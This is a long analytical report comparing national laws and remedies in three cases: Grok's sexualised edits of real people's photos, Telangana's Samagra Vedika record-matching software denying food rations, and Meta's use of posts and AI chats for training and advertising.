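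Both totals count images rather than victims, and one woman could appear in dozens of them. The CCDH counted people in swimwear as sexualised. It did not examine users' prompts, so some of the images it counted may have been generated from a written description rather than edited from a photograph. It also did not assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

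### What the company changed

Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, first responded by laughing at the images. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to the news aggregator Newswav. Particle.news reports that the company also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. But Engadget reported later that month that the separate Grok app still undressed people.

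In June the magazine *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In a filing before its stock market listing, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

The company mostly blames its users. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. In November X said that people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, which should refuse requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". A bikini picture is not usually considered explicit, so this statement covers less than the January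 ban did.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) attributes more of the failure to the company. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, but X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

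### Harm to the people in the pictures

On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. Reuters reported that strangers then used Grok to edit the photograph to show her in a bikini, and that when she protested, others asked for more explicit versions. She said she felt ashamed of a body that was not even hers. Samantha Smith, a British journalist, told the BBC that an edited picture of her felt as violating as a real nude or bikini picture would have.

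In both cases, people could see that Grok had made the pictures, so the harm did not depend on deceiving anyone. They could also see strangers treating a woman as sexual material under her own post. Speaking up can make this worse, as it did for Yukari. A group of women suing xAI in California asked to remain anonymous, and the judge agreed that their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

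Research on the long-term effects mostly concerns more explicit material. Euronews (2026) cites a study that found higher odds of self-harm, suicide plans and suicide attempts among people who had received threats to post sexually explicit media without consent. This does not prove that the threats were the cause, since people who are already vulnerable may be more likely to receive them. The study is also weak evidence about the effects of bikini pictures, which nobody seems to have measured separately.

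### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* also lists the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and the Philippines among the countries that investigated, demanded removals or blocked access. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, and Ireland's data-protection authority opened another under the GDPR. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026, according to Vergnolle.

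Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its case against X on 12 January. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October and had made no provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the case does not cover xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026), because the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can do about images that people make with a standalone chatbot. The law firm Katten explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites, and cannot generate pornography. If a user shares an AI picture on a platform such as X, the Act treats it like any other post.

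In the United States, the response has mostly been lawsuits. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, claiming it misled consumers about Grok's safety. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued, over sexual images of minors, which are plainly illegal. The women in California hope to represent others in their position, and a federal judge has refused to pause their case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. No court has yet ruled on whether xAI is liable to them.

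### One bikini picture under different laws

Suppose a man takes a photograph of a colleague in office clothes, uses an AI tool to turn it into a realistic picture of her in a bikini, and posts it. He does this once, without threatening her or demanding money.

Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares deepfake offences in more than a dozen countries and states. The first three columns of this table concern a nude picture, to show what the new laws clearly cover, and the last concerns the bikini picture:

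| Place | Making a nude deepfake | Sharing it | Offering the tool | Does the bikini picture count as intimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Offence | Offence | Platforms have duties; ministers have announced a ban on single-purpose apps | Probably not |
| Northern Ireland (August 2026) | No specific offence | No specific offence | Platforms have duties | Depends on a future law |
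| United States | Offence in some states, not federally | Federal offence | No federal offence; Minnesota fines providers | Not under federal law |
| South Korea | Offence | Offence | No specific offence | Possibly |
| Australia | Offence in some states | Federal offence | Government has promised a ban | Probably not, unless the pose is sexual |
| India | No specific offence | Only under general obscenity laws | No specific offence | Probably not, but she can demand removal |

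In England and Wales, a picture is intimate if it shows someone doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual, or if it shows genitals, buttocks or breasts that are bare or covered only by underwear or see-through clothing. A bikini is not underwear, though it covers about as much, and the law professor Clare McGlynn told the *Guardian* in January that a request only to put someone in a bikini would not strictly fall under the law. A prosecutor could argue that a sexual pose made the picture intimate, or use an older offence of sending grossly offensive or indecent messages.

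Parliament created the offence of making such images in 2025, but the government brought it into force only in February 2026, after the worst weeks on X. Sharing them was already an offence, but when Grok's account posted a picture at a user's request, the user could dispute having shared it. Ministers have said that their ban on such tools would apply to apps that do nothing except undress people, whereas Grok has other functions.

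**Northern Ireland.** An existing offence covers sharing private sexual photographs to cause distress, but it excludes pictures that are sexual only because someone altered them. Bailie reports that the justice minister planned to use a sentencing bill to create offences of making, requesting, sharing and threatening to share "sexually explicit" deepfakes. If the final text keeps that wording, the bikini picture will probably remain lawful. The Online Safety Act covers the whole United Kingdom, so X may have to remove a nude deepfake posted from Belfast even though the person who posted it has committed no specific offence there.

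In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable adult without consent. This includes a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture, if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. The maximum sentence is two years. The picture must show uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus or a female nipple, or else sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, so an ordinary bikini picture does not qualify. Since May 2026, platforms must remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Act gives no right to request removal to someone whose photograph was edited to show them in an ordinary bikini. Texas and Florida also punish people who make sexual deepfakes.

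South Korean law punishes anyone who edits a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could cause sexual desire or shame. It does not list body parts. Making such a picture carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or viewing one carries up to three. In 2020 the Supreme Court applied a similar provision on secret filming and held that a video of a woman in leggings on a bus could qualify, although her clothes covered her. The ruling suggests that judges may also read the law on edited images broadly. By that reasoning, the bikini picture could be criminal, depending on how the man edited and presented it.

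Under Australian federal law, sending sexual deepfakes carries up to six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made them. The offence only covers material showing a sexual pose or activity, the sexual organs, the anal region or a woman's breasts. New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia also make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes. A separate civil scheme lets the online safety regulator order the removal of intimate images, including pictures of someone without religious or cultural clothing that they always wear in public. The regulator could therefore act for a woman who always wears a headscarf in public when it might not act for a colleague who doesn't wear one.

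**India.** Indian law has no specific offence for sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors can use general offences, such as publishing obscene material online or insulting a woman's modesty, but would have to persuade a court that a bikini picture falls under one of them. The rules for online platforms may help a victim more. A person can demand that a platform remove "artificially morphed images" of them, even if the images show no nudity, and the platform must act within hours.

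### The EU's ban on the tools

The EU has focused on the companies that make the tools. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on AI systems that undress people. The member states and the European Parliament added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect on 2 December.

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the ban applies to a company in two situations. In the first, the system is intended to make intimate pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or sexual images of children. In the second, such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The second situation could cover a general chatbot like Grok. The Act's usual fines for banned practices apply, with a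 lower maximum for small companies. The ban also covers organisations that use a system to make such pictures, but not individuals who do so at home.

The European Union's ban also leaves out bikini pictures. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the ban to realistic pictures of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". A company could therefore sell an app that edits a photograph of any stranger to show them in a bikini without breaking this ban.

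The GDPR has no such limit. A clothed photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, and so is the edited version. A man who posts the edit publicly would struggle to find a legal basis, and she could ask for deletion and compensation. Privacy International reports that European authorities have treated Grok's pictures as potentially unlawful processing of personal data. The Irish investigation is meant to decide whether X had a legal basis and built in enough data protection, and it could help people whose pictures no criminal law covers.

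### Why defamation, copyright and publicity rights often fail

A woman with no claim under the new laws might sue under the older law of defamation, which requires a false statement that damages her reputation. If the picture appears under a public request to Grok, viewers know that it is fake, and the man who requested it can argue that he made no statement about her. She has a better case if he passes the picture off as real. Even then, English law requires serious harm to her reputation, and a court might find that a bikini picture causes none, since many people post real ones of themselves.

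Copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photograph. A woman whose selfie was edited can ask the platform to remove the edited version as an infringement, which may be her fastest remedy. If a friend or an employer took the photograph, the claim belongs to them. In the United States, the owner normally has to register the copyright before suing, and damages are based on lost income from the photograph and the infringer's profits, not on the woman's humiliation.

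The right of publicity, which many American states recognise, lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. It mostly suits celebrities, who can show what an advertiser would have paid. A man who posts an edited picture to amuse his friends is not using it commercially. A claim against xAI might do better, because for a few days in January the company offered the feature on X only to paying users. But xAI could answer that it was selling an editing tool, not the likeness of the person in the photograph. England has no general right of publicity. The singer Rihanna stopped the retailer Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her picture in 2015 because customers might have thought she had approved it. Nobody would think that an office worker had endorsed Grok because it was used to edit her photograph.

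Denmark has drafted a law that would use copyright to give everyone rights over AI imitations of their features. Bailie notes that people still disagree about whether such rights are needed and whether they belong in copyright law. But the rights would apply even if the person isn't famous and the image doesn't show nudity. In countries that recognise a general claim for invasion of privacy, a woman whose photograph was edited could also try that.

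### Definitions, consent and free expression

If the bikini picture does harm, legislators could widen the definition of an intimate picture to include it. The main objection is that a wide definition would also cover legitimate expression. Tech Policy Press reports that AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie circulated online in 2026. Those images look purely degrading, but a cartoonist might draw a minister in swimming trunks to mock a holiday taken during a flood. A law against all revealing pictures made without consent would let the minister have the cartoonist prosecuted.

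American courts are likely to take this objection seriously, because the First Amendment usually requires such a law to go no further than necessary. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which carries fines of up to $500,000 per violation, passed with one vote against. xAI sued to block it, with the support of the federal Justice Department. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and another free-speech group also thought some of the wording too broad. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) makes the same criticism but calls dislike of the apps reasonable. In September a judge left the law in force while the case continues, but has not yet decided whether it violates the First Amendment.

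Supporters of consent-based rules argue that legal lists of body parts are a poor measure of harm. A swimwear model may not care about one more bikini picture, but a teacher in a conservative town could lose her job over one. Both could say whether they had consented. Under a consent-based rule, prosecutors also do not have to prove why someone made the picture, which is difficult when he says it was a joke. Bailie finds that some countries, including England and Wales, now have consent-based offences, though these still depend on a definition of intimacy.

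The law needs a condition besides lack of consent, because nobody asks a politician's permission for a caricature. South Korea's law refers to sexual shame, which covers the bikini picture but leaves people unsure what is legal. Legislators could reduce that problem by varying the penalty. They could reserve prison for explicit pictures and, for realistic but less explicit ones, give the person shown a right to have them removed, with an exception for satire and news. Platforms might still delete some satire to be safe, as they may under India's rule, but that would be less harmful than convicting a cartoonist.

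### What victims still cannot get

Even a victim whose picture is clearly intimate has trouble getting all the copies removed. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline starts only when she sends a valid request, so she has to find the picture first, and other people may have saved it by then. The Minnesota judge wrote that many such images stay online forever. The victim may never learn who made the picture, because the account may be anonymous and neither the platform nor the AI company has to tell her without a legal order.

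The new laws may not bring her any money either. She cannot sue under the Take It Down Act, so she depends on prosecutors and the FTC to enforce it. Fines under the EU's ban and Britain's Online Safety Act go to public authorities. The EU regulation leaves compensation to other laws, and an Ofcom ruling against X would not by itself entitle anyone whose picture appeared there to compensation.

She also can't count on a ban to remove the tools. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, the day after the EU's ban took effect, that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

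## An algorithm that cut food subsidies in Telangana, India

Since 2016, the Indian state of Telangana has used software called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare. The software joins records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. It has sometimes attributed one person's car to someone with a similar name, and poor families have been refused subsidised food as a result.

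India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles poor families to subsidized food, so denying it to an eligible family is unlawful, and several families have gone to court. But no statute governed how the state could combine the records or required anyone to test the software before the state used it.

### How the software joins records

Posidex Technologies, a private company, first built the system for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food subsidies the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), a reprint of an Al Jazeera investigation.

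To get a food security card, usually called a ration card, a family in a city must earn less than 200,000 rupees (about $2,400) a year. The limit is lower in the countryside. Nobody in the family may own a four-wheeled vehicle, hold a regular job or run a business such as a shop. Officials used to check eligibility by visiting homes and reading documents. Now they must also look up the software's answer and give reasons and evidence if they disagree with it.

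The software has to find each applicant in databases that share no common identity number and often spell the same name differently. It does this by entity resolution, a technique for deciding which records refer to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes three stages:

1. Narrow the search. The state had more than 380 million records. Comparing each with every other would take about 70 million billion comparisons, so the software cleans the data and compares only records that already look similar.
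2. Compare. For each remaining pair, a model calculates how likely the two records are to describe the same person. If the score passes a threshold, the software treats them as a match.
3. Group. The software gathers all the matching records into one profile.

The software's exact design is secret. Amnesty infers from a presentation the state gave to the World Bank that the software compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.

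Suppose a rickshaw puller called Abdul Karim applies for a ration card, and a different man, Abdul Kareem Khan, lives nearby and owns a car. In this invented example, the software gives each field a similarity between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a weight:

| Field | Ration application | Vehicle register | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Abdul Karim | Abdul Kareem Khan | 0.85 | 50 | 42.5 |
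| Address | 4-2-18, Kalapather | 4-2-81, Kala Pathar | 0.90 | 30 | 27 |
| Father's name | Abdul Rahim | A. Raheem | 0.80 | 20 | 16 |
| Date of birth | 3 May 1955 | Missing | – | – | – |
| Total | | | | 100 | 85.5 |

With a threshold of 80, the software treats the two men as one person, so Karim's family appears to own a car. The vehicle register doesn't include birth dates, which would have told the men apart.

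A threshold of 90 would prevent Karim's false match. But suppose another applicant, Mohammed Yusuf, does own a car, and the register lists him as "Md Yousuf" at an old address. If that pair scores 84, a threshold of 90 would miss the match. No threshold gets both men right, because Karim's false match scores higher than Yusuf's true one.

The grouping stage can make a false match worse. If the software has already linked Khan's car to his house and shop, it attributes all three to Karim. The software also links people to their relatives, so a mistake about one man can disqualify his whole household.

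Amnesty argues that the state has an incentive to set the threshold low, because it has to justify the cost of the software by finding enough ineligible people. That is plausible, but nobody outside the project knows where the threshold is. Amnesty planned to test Posidex's general-purpose matching product with made-up records, but gave up after a year because access cost too much. Its analysis therefore explains how such mistakes can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

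### Bismillah Bee's rice

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016. She applied to renew it, and in 2021 officials refused because she supposedly had a car. The software had confused her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Her husband was seriously ill with mouth cancer at the time and has since died.

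The card had let the couple buy up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. Losing it could cost them 468 rupees (more than $5) a month.

Bee traced the car's registration number to its real owner with help from ASEEM, a local non-profit. Officials admitted the mistake but then said her family earned too much to qualify. Bee told reporters that nobody had visited the family, and the reporters found that the claim about their income was untrue.

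Another Hyderabad woman, Maher Bee, applied for a card in 2018, and officials refused her in 2021 for the same reason. Polio had paralysed her husband's left leg, and he could not drive. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found her eligible, but she had to wait until the state next issued new cards. By January 2024 Bismillah Bee had gone without rations for more than seven years.

An official who visited either home would probably have noticed something was wrong. Samagra Vedika made the original mistakes, but officials did not use their power to overrule it.

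### How many cards did the state cancel?

The state's own figures don't support the common claim in news reports that Samagra Vedika caused the loss of about 2 million ration cards. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020) describes a sworn statement in which the state admitted cancelling 1,861,171 cards since 2014. It cancelled 1.171 million of them in 2014, two years before Samagra Vedika existed. The remaining roughly 690,000 include 521,000 cancelled in 2016 and 40,684 in 2019.

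Many of the later cancellations may not have involved record-matching across databases either. The state was also using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, to remove duplicate cards. It said it had cancelled two of the cards because the holders had not collected rations for six months. Both families told The Caravan that they had tried, but the shop's machine had not recognised their fingerprints. Nobody has published a count of the cards that the state cancelled because of Samagra Vedika.

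Al Jazeera also reported that the state refused 142,086 new applications without notice between 2014 and 2019. The Hans India reported that officials later rejected 106,818 applications in a single month, many without inspecting the home.

### What the recheck found

In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India ordered Telangana to recheck cancelled cards in the field. By July of that year, 491,899 people had applied for a recheck, and officials had processed 205,734 of the applications and approved 15,471:

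$$\frac{15{,}471}{205{,}734} \approx 7.5\%$$

The reporters concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. That doesn't follow, because the rate covers only people whose applications officials had already processed. People who knew they were eligible were probably more likely to apply, so the rate among all cancelled cards could be lower. If the state had been right to cancel everyone else's card, the rate would be 15,471 out of roughly 1.9 million, or 0.8%.

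The true rate could also be higher. Some wrongly excluded people had probably moved away or never heard about the recheck. Officials may also have repeated their mistakes, as when they rejected Bismillah Bee a second time over her income. But some of the 15,471 may have become eligible only after losing their cards.

The recheck shows that thousands of families who qualified for food in 2022 were not getting it. The 7.5% figure is not Samagra Vedika's error rate, because the recheck included people who had lost their cards for other reasons and did not test how well the software matched records.

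### Fraud, savings and accuracy

The state defends the software by pointing to a real problem. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, said that before Samagra Vedika, officials used their discretion to decide who was eligible, which led to corruption. Another official, G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, said that people with cars or large plots of land were claiming food meant for the poor while some eligible people got nothing. Posidex advertises that it can save a state "a few hundred crores" (a few billion rupees) a year. India's finance ministry praised the project in its economic survey for 2018–19.

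Cancelling an eligible family's card saves the state as much as cancelling a fraudulent one, so the savings don't show that the software works. The software also can't stop theft by the dealers who run ration shops. Maher Bee's family paid ten rupees a kilogram, instead of three, for rice that dealers had diverted from the scheme.

The state has published no data to support its claims about accuracy. It has said that the software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that the state has corrected most of these errors. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said the software was up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications, and that Al Jazeera had found a "single case" of wrongful exclusion. But Al Jazeera's reporters had visited three of the families in the Supreme Court petition and confirmed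 that the software was wrong about all three.

As with searches for anonymous accounts, even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when few people fit the description. If 2% of applicants own cars, and the software identifies all of them but wrongly lists 1% of the rest as owners, nearly a third of the applicants it flags have no car.

### Which parts may have been illegal?

The clearest legal problem was that the state cancelled cards without telling families, who found out at the ration shop. An unnamed official admitted to The Caravan that the legal process required a notice, but said sending so many was "not practical". Indian courts generally require the state to hear people before taking away a benefit they already have.

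S.Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in 2020. The Telangana High Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the pandemic lockdown was over. On appeal, the Supreme Court called that decision "cryptic". In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), it ordered a field check of all cards that the state had cancelled under the central government's 2016 instructions. It also told the state's top civil servant to explain what checks the state had made before cancelling them. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) takes its title from a remark at the hearing. The order was interim, and the court does not appear to have issued a final ruling on whether the cancellations were illegal.

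Whether the state could lawfully combine the data is disputed. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy, which the state may restrict only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. In HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020), Rao argued that preventing welfare fraud was a legitimate aim. He said the state needed nobody's consent because its departments already held the data. Smitha Krishna Prasad of the National Law University in Delhi replied that a legitimate aim is not enough, and that a law letting one department collect data for one purpose does not authorise others to use it for something else.

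Prasad has the better argument, because the officials named no statute that authorised the profiles. According to The News Minute, Masood's lawyer also told the Supreme Court that the computerised cancellations violated *Puttaswamy*. The 2022 order does not mention privacy or algorithms.

No specific rule required the state to test the software or publish its error rates, but India's Right to Information Act lets public bodies withhold trade secrets unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure. Officials refused to release the source code because Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty says they never considered the public interest, so the refusal may have been open to challenge.

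### India's data-protection law and AI guidelines

When the state was cancelling the cards, India had no general data-protection law. Its rules on sensitive personal data bound companies but not the government. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the central government issued the rules under it in November 2025. The provisions setting up a regulator took effect immediately, but most of the duties to protect people's data don't apply until May 2027.

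Even then, the Act will be of limited use to someone like Bismillah Bee. It lets the state process personal data without consent to provide subsidies and benefits, including data from government databases that the central government has approved for this purpose. The central government can also exempt state bodies altogether on grounds such as security or public order. People's rights to see and correct their data mostly cover data they have consented to share, which probably excludes a profile the state built itself. Any penalties go to the government, and victims get no compensation.

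The Act's most useful provision for her is a duty to keep personal data accurate if it is likely to affect a decision about someone. "Syed Ali owns a car" is a false statement about Syed Ali, so the state would have a weak defence if it argued that both men's records were correct and only the link between them was wrong. The rules also require the state to tell people that it is using their data for a benefit and whom they can ask about it. A regulator could penalise a department for breaking these duties, but it doesn't decide who gets a ration card.

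The India AI Governance Guidelines, also from November 2025, call for AI that is fair, accountable and understandable, and recommend ways for people to complain. They are soft law, so Telangana could have ignored them without legal consequence. They also advise against a separate AI statute for now.

The requirement to hear people first would have made the most difference, and it didn't depend on any of these newer measures. If the state had sent Bee the car's registration number and given her a month to reply before refusing her, she could have shown the car wasn't hers. But when she proved it, officials refused her on a different ground, so she would also have needed someone independent to appeal to. The food security law already provides for district grievance officers and a state food commission, but they are of little use to people who don't know why they lost their food.

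### The Dutch court's ruling on SyRI

A Dutch court stopped a similar system in 2020 after civil-rights groups and a trade union sued. The System Risk Indication, or SyRI, let government agencies pool data on work, benefits, taxes, housing and other subjects to find people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government would not reveal how SyRI calculated risk, so neither the court nor the people whose data SyRI used could check whether it was biased or wrong. The court held that the statute behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It used the GDPR's principles, such as transparency, to interpret that right but did not decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR. The government did not appeal.

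The Dutch court stopped SyRI without anyone having to prove that it had accused them wrongly. A high risk score from SyRI could lead only to an investigation, which is much less serious than losing food. The Dutch parliament had also passed a statute for SyRI, whereas Telangana had none for Samagra Vedika. The test in *Puttaswamy* is similar to the one the Dutch court applied, so an Indian court could stop Samagra Vedika on similar grounds. But the Indian cases have mostly been about getting people their rations back, and judges can order that without ruling on the software.

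Europe's stronger law did not protect everyone, however. Over many years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. The GDPR was in force for part of that time. One of the tax authority's risk models factored in whether applicants were Dutch citizens. The data-protection authority fined the tax authority only after many families had fallen into debt.

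### Telangana's new cards

A new state government took office in December 2023 and kept using Samagra Vedika for ration cards. But it also sent teams door to door to check applicants' details, including vehicles and electricity bills, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. The number of cards has risen from about 9 million to 10.5 million, covering 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31*. Some families the state had wrongly excluded have probably received new cards, but nobody has published a count.

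The government also plans a "unified card" that would combine each resident's welfare records. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports that the plan includes a state identity number and AI profiling to remove the "human interface" from welfare. Death certificates would go automatically to the pensions database, so that the state can stop paying people who have died. A false match could stop a living person's pension.

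In July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the government to suspend the plan until the legislature passes a law for it. They want an audit of Samagra Vedika and a human review before the state denies anyone a benefit. They also asked the government to carry out the field checks that the Supreme Court ordered in 2022.

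## Meta's use of posts and AI chats under different national laws

India had no general data-protection law when Telangana was cancelling ration cards, but that case alone can't show how much such a law would have helped. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a better comparison because it has treated its users in much the same way in many countries, but what they could refuse depended on where they lived. It trains AI models on their public posts and photographs. In December 2025 it also began using their conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements they see.

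### Posts as training data, chats as advertising data

Meta trains a model by feeding it huge numbers of posts, comments, photographs and captions and adjusting it until it gets better at producing similar material. At an Australian Senate hearing in September 2024, Meta's global privacy policy director, Melinda Claybaugh, first denied and then, under questioning, admitted that the company had used Australians' posts going back to 2007, Fortune (2024) reported. Meta left out children's accounts but included photographs of children that adults had posted publicly, according to The Nightly's *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos*.

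The harm is mostly that people lose control over what they wrote. Someone who posted for friends in 2007 did not expect the post to be used to train an AI model, which may repeat it. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, cites experiments in which researchers got language models, including a version of Meta's Llama, to reproduce training data, some of which contained personal contact details. Pesch, a scholar of data-protection law, worries more that a model will generate false claims about someone who appears in its training data. Both risks are real, but nobody appears to have traced an injury to a particular Facebook post.

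Conversations with a chatbot are often more intimate than public posts. Meta's *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025) gives the harmless example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for boots. Meta says it doesn't choose advertisements based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. This list closely follows the GDPR's categories of sensitive data, so European law may have influenced what Meta does elsewhere. But the list omits debt, divorce and grief, and Meta makes this promise only about advertisements, not recommended posts.

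### What users could refuse

The table compares Pakistan with six places that have some kind of privacy law. Pakistan had drafted several data-protection bills but still had no general data-protection law at the start of 2026.

| Place | Notice of AI training | Way to refuse training | Ads based on AI chats, from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notifications in 2024 and 2025 | Objection form | Not introduced at first |
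| United Kingdom | Notifications from September 2024 | Objection form | Not introduced at first |
| United States | General privacy policy | Hide posts from the public | Notice, but no opt-out |
| Brazil | Privacy policy; from September 2024, emails and notifications | Form behind eight steps, later simplified | Notice, but apparently no opt-out |
| Australia | General privacy policy | Hide posts from the public | Notice, but apparently no opt-out |
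| South Korea | Disputed | Disputed | Not introduced at first |
| Pakistan | General privacy policy | Hide posts from the public | Notice, but apparently no opt-out |

The last column is partly inferred, because Meta announced the change for "most regions" without listing them. Fortune (2025) reported that only the EU, the UK and South Korea were exempt at first. Users elsewhere could still adjust their advertising preferences, keep WhatsApp separate from their other Meta accounts, or stop using the chatbot.

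Americans had little legal protection. In July 2024, Meta had paused the training in Europe but was already doing it in the United States. No national law there protects online privacy (Fortune, 2024). State privacy laws mostly exclude publicly available information, including most public posts. Many of them let people opt out of targeted advertising, but they usually define it as advertising based on people's activity on other companies' websites and apps. That right doesn't cover a conversation with Meta AI inside Instagram, because it takes place on Meta's own service.

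Australia has a general privacy statute with no blanket exclusion for public posts. The statute restricts the use of personal information for new purposes that people would not reasonably expect, so Meta's AI training may have been unlawful there, but no court has ruled on this. *Meta admits to collecting Australians' data* (Muscat, 2024) reports that Claybaugh told the senators Europeans could opt out but Australians could not. She said the difference was due to unresolved questions about how European privacy law applies to AI training. The Senate committee published its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) responded in April 2026.

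Civil-society groups in South Korea have accused Meta and X of unlawfully collecting personal data to train AI, and their complaint led to a preliminary inquiry, according to MLex's *Meta, X face privacy scrutiny over AI training with user data*.

### Why the GDPR allowed the training

Under the GDPR, Meta could have asked users for consent, but most would probably have ignored the request or refused. It relied instead on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require permission but has three conditions:

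1. The company must have a real, lawful and clearly stated interest. Meta's was commercial, to develop and sell a conversational assistant.
2. It must need the data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's.

People also have a right to object. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, Meta (2025) promised to honour every objection it received through an online form, which covers both public posts and conversations with Meta AI.

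A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began, but the court refused on 23 May 2025. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that the judges accepted Meta's evidence that it had considered alternatives, such as artificial data, and found them less suitable. On the third condition, they gave weight to Meta's using only public posts, removing direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and letting people object beforehand. They also held that users could expect AI training on anything they had posted since 26 June 2024, because Facebook had told them about its plans by then. Meta started training four days after the decision.

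The court even cited the EU's AI Act in Meta's favour, because the Act acknowledges that models need enormous amounts of data.

The hardest question concerned sensitive data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A user who posts publicly about her own illness and her sister's has arguably made her own illness public, but her sister did not choose to disclose hers. The court still allowed the training. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable".

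Pesch criticises the court for relying partly on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges had seemed to hold the opposite view then, though one of them was on the consumer organisation's side. Hamburg's regulator told the court that it would act against Meta, but dropped the plan after the judgment. In August 2025 another German court dismissed a second case because it was not urgent. Both cases were requests for emergency orders, which courts decide after a quick review, so neither finally settled whether the training complies with the GDPR.

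European law did improve the terms for users. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. The commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) records that Meta paused its plans in June 2024 after the regulator raised concerns. Before starting again, Meta made the objection form easier to use, gave users more notice, and added filters to the training data and the models' outputs.

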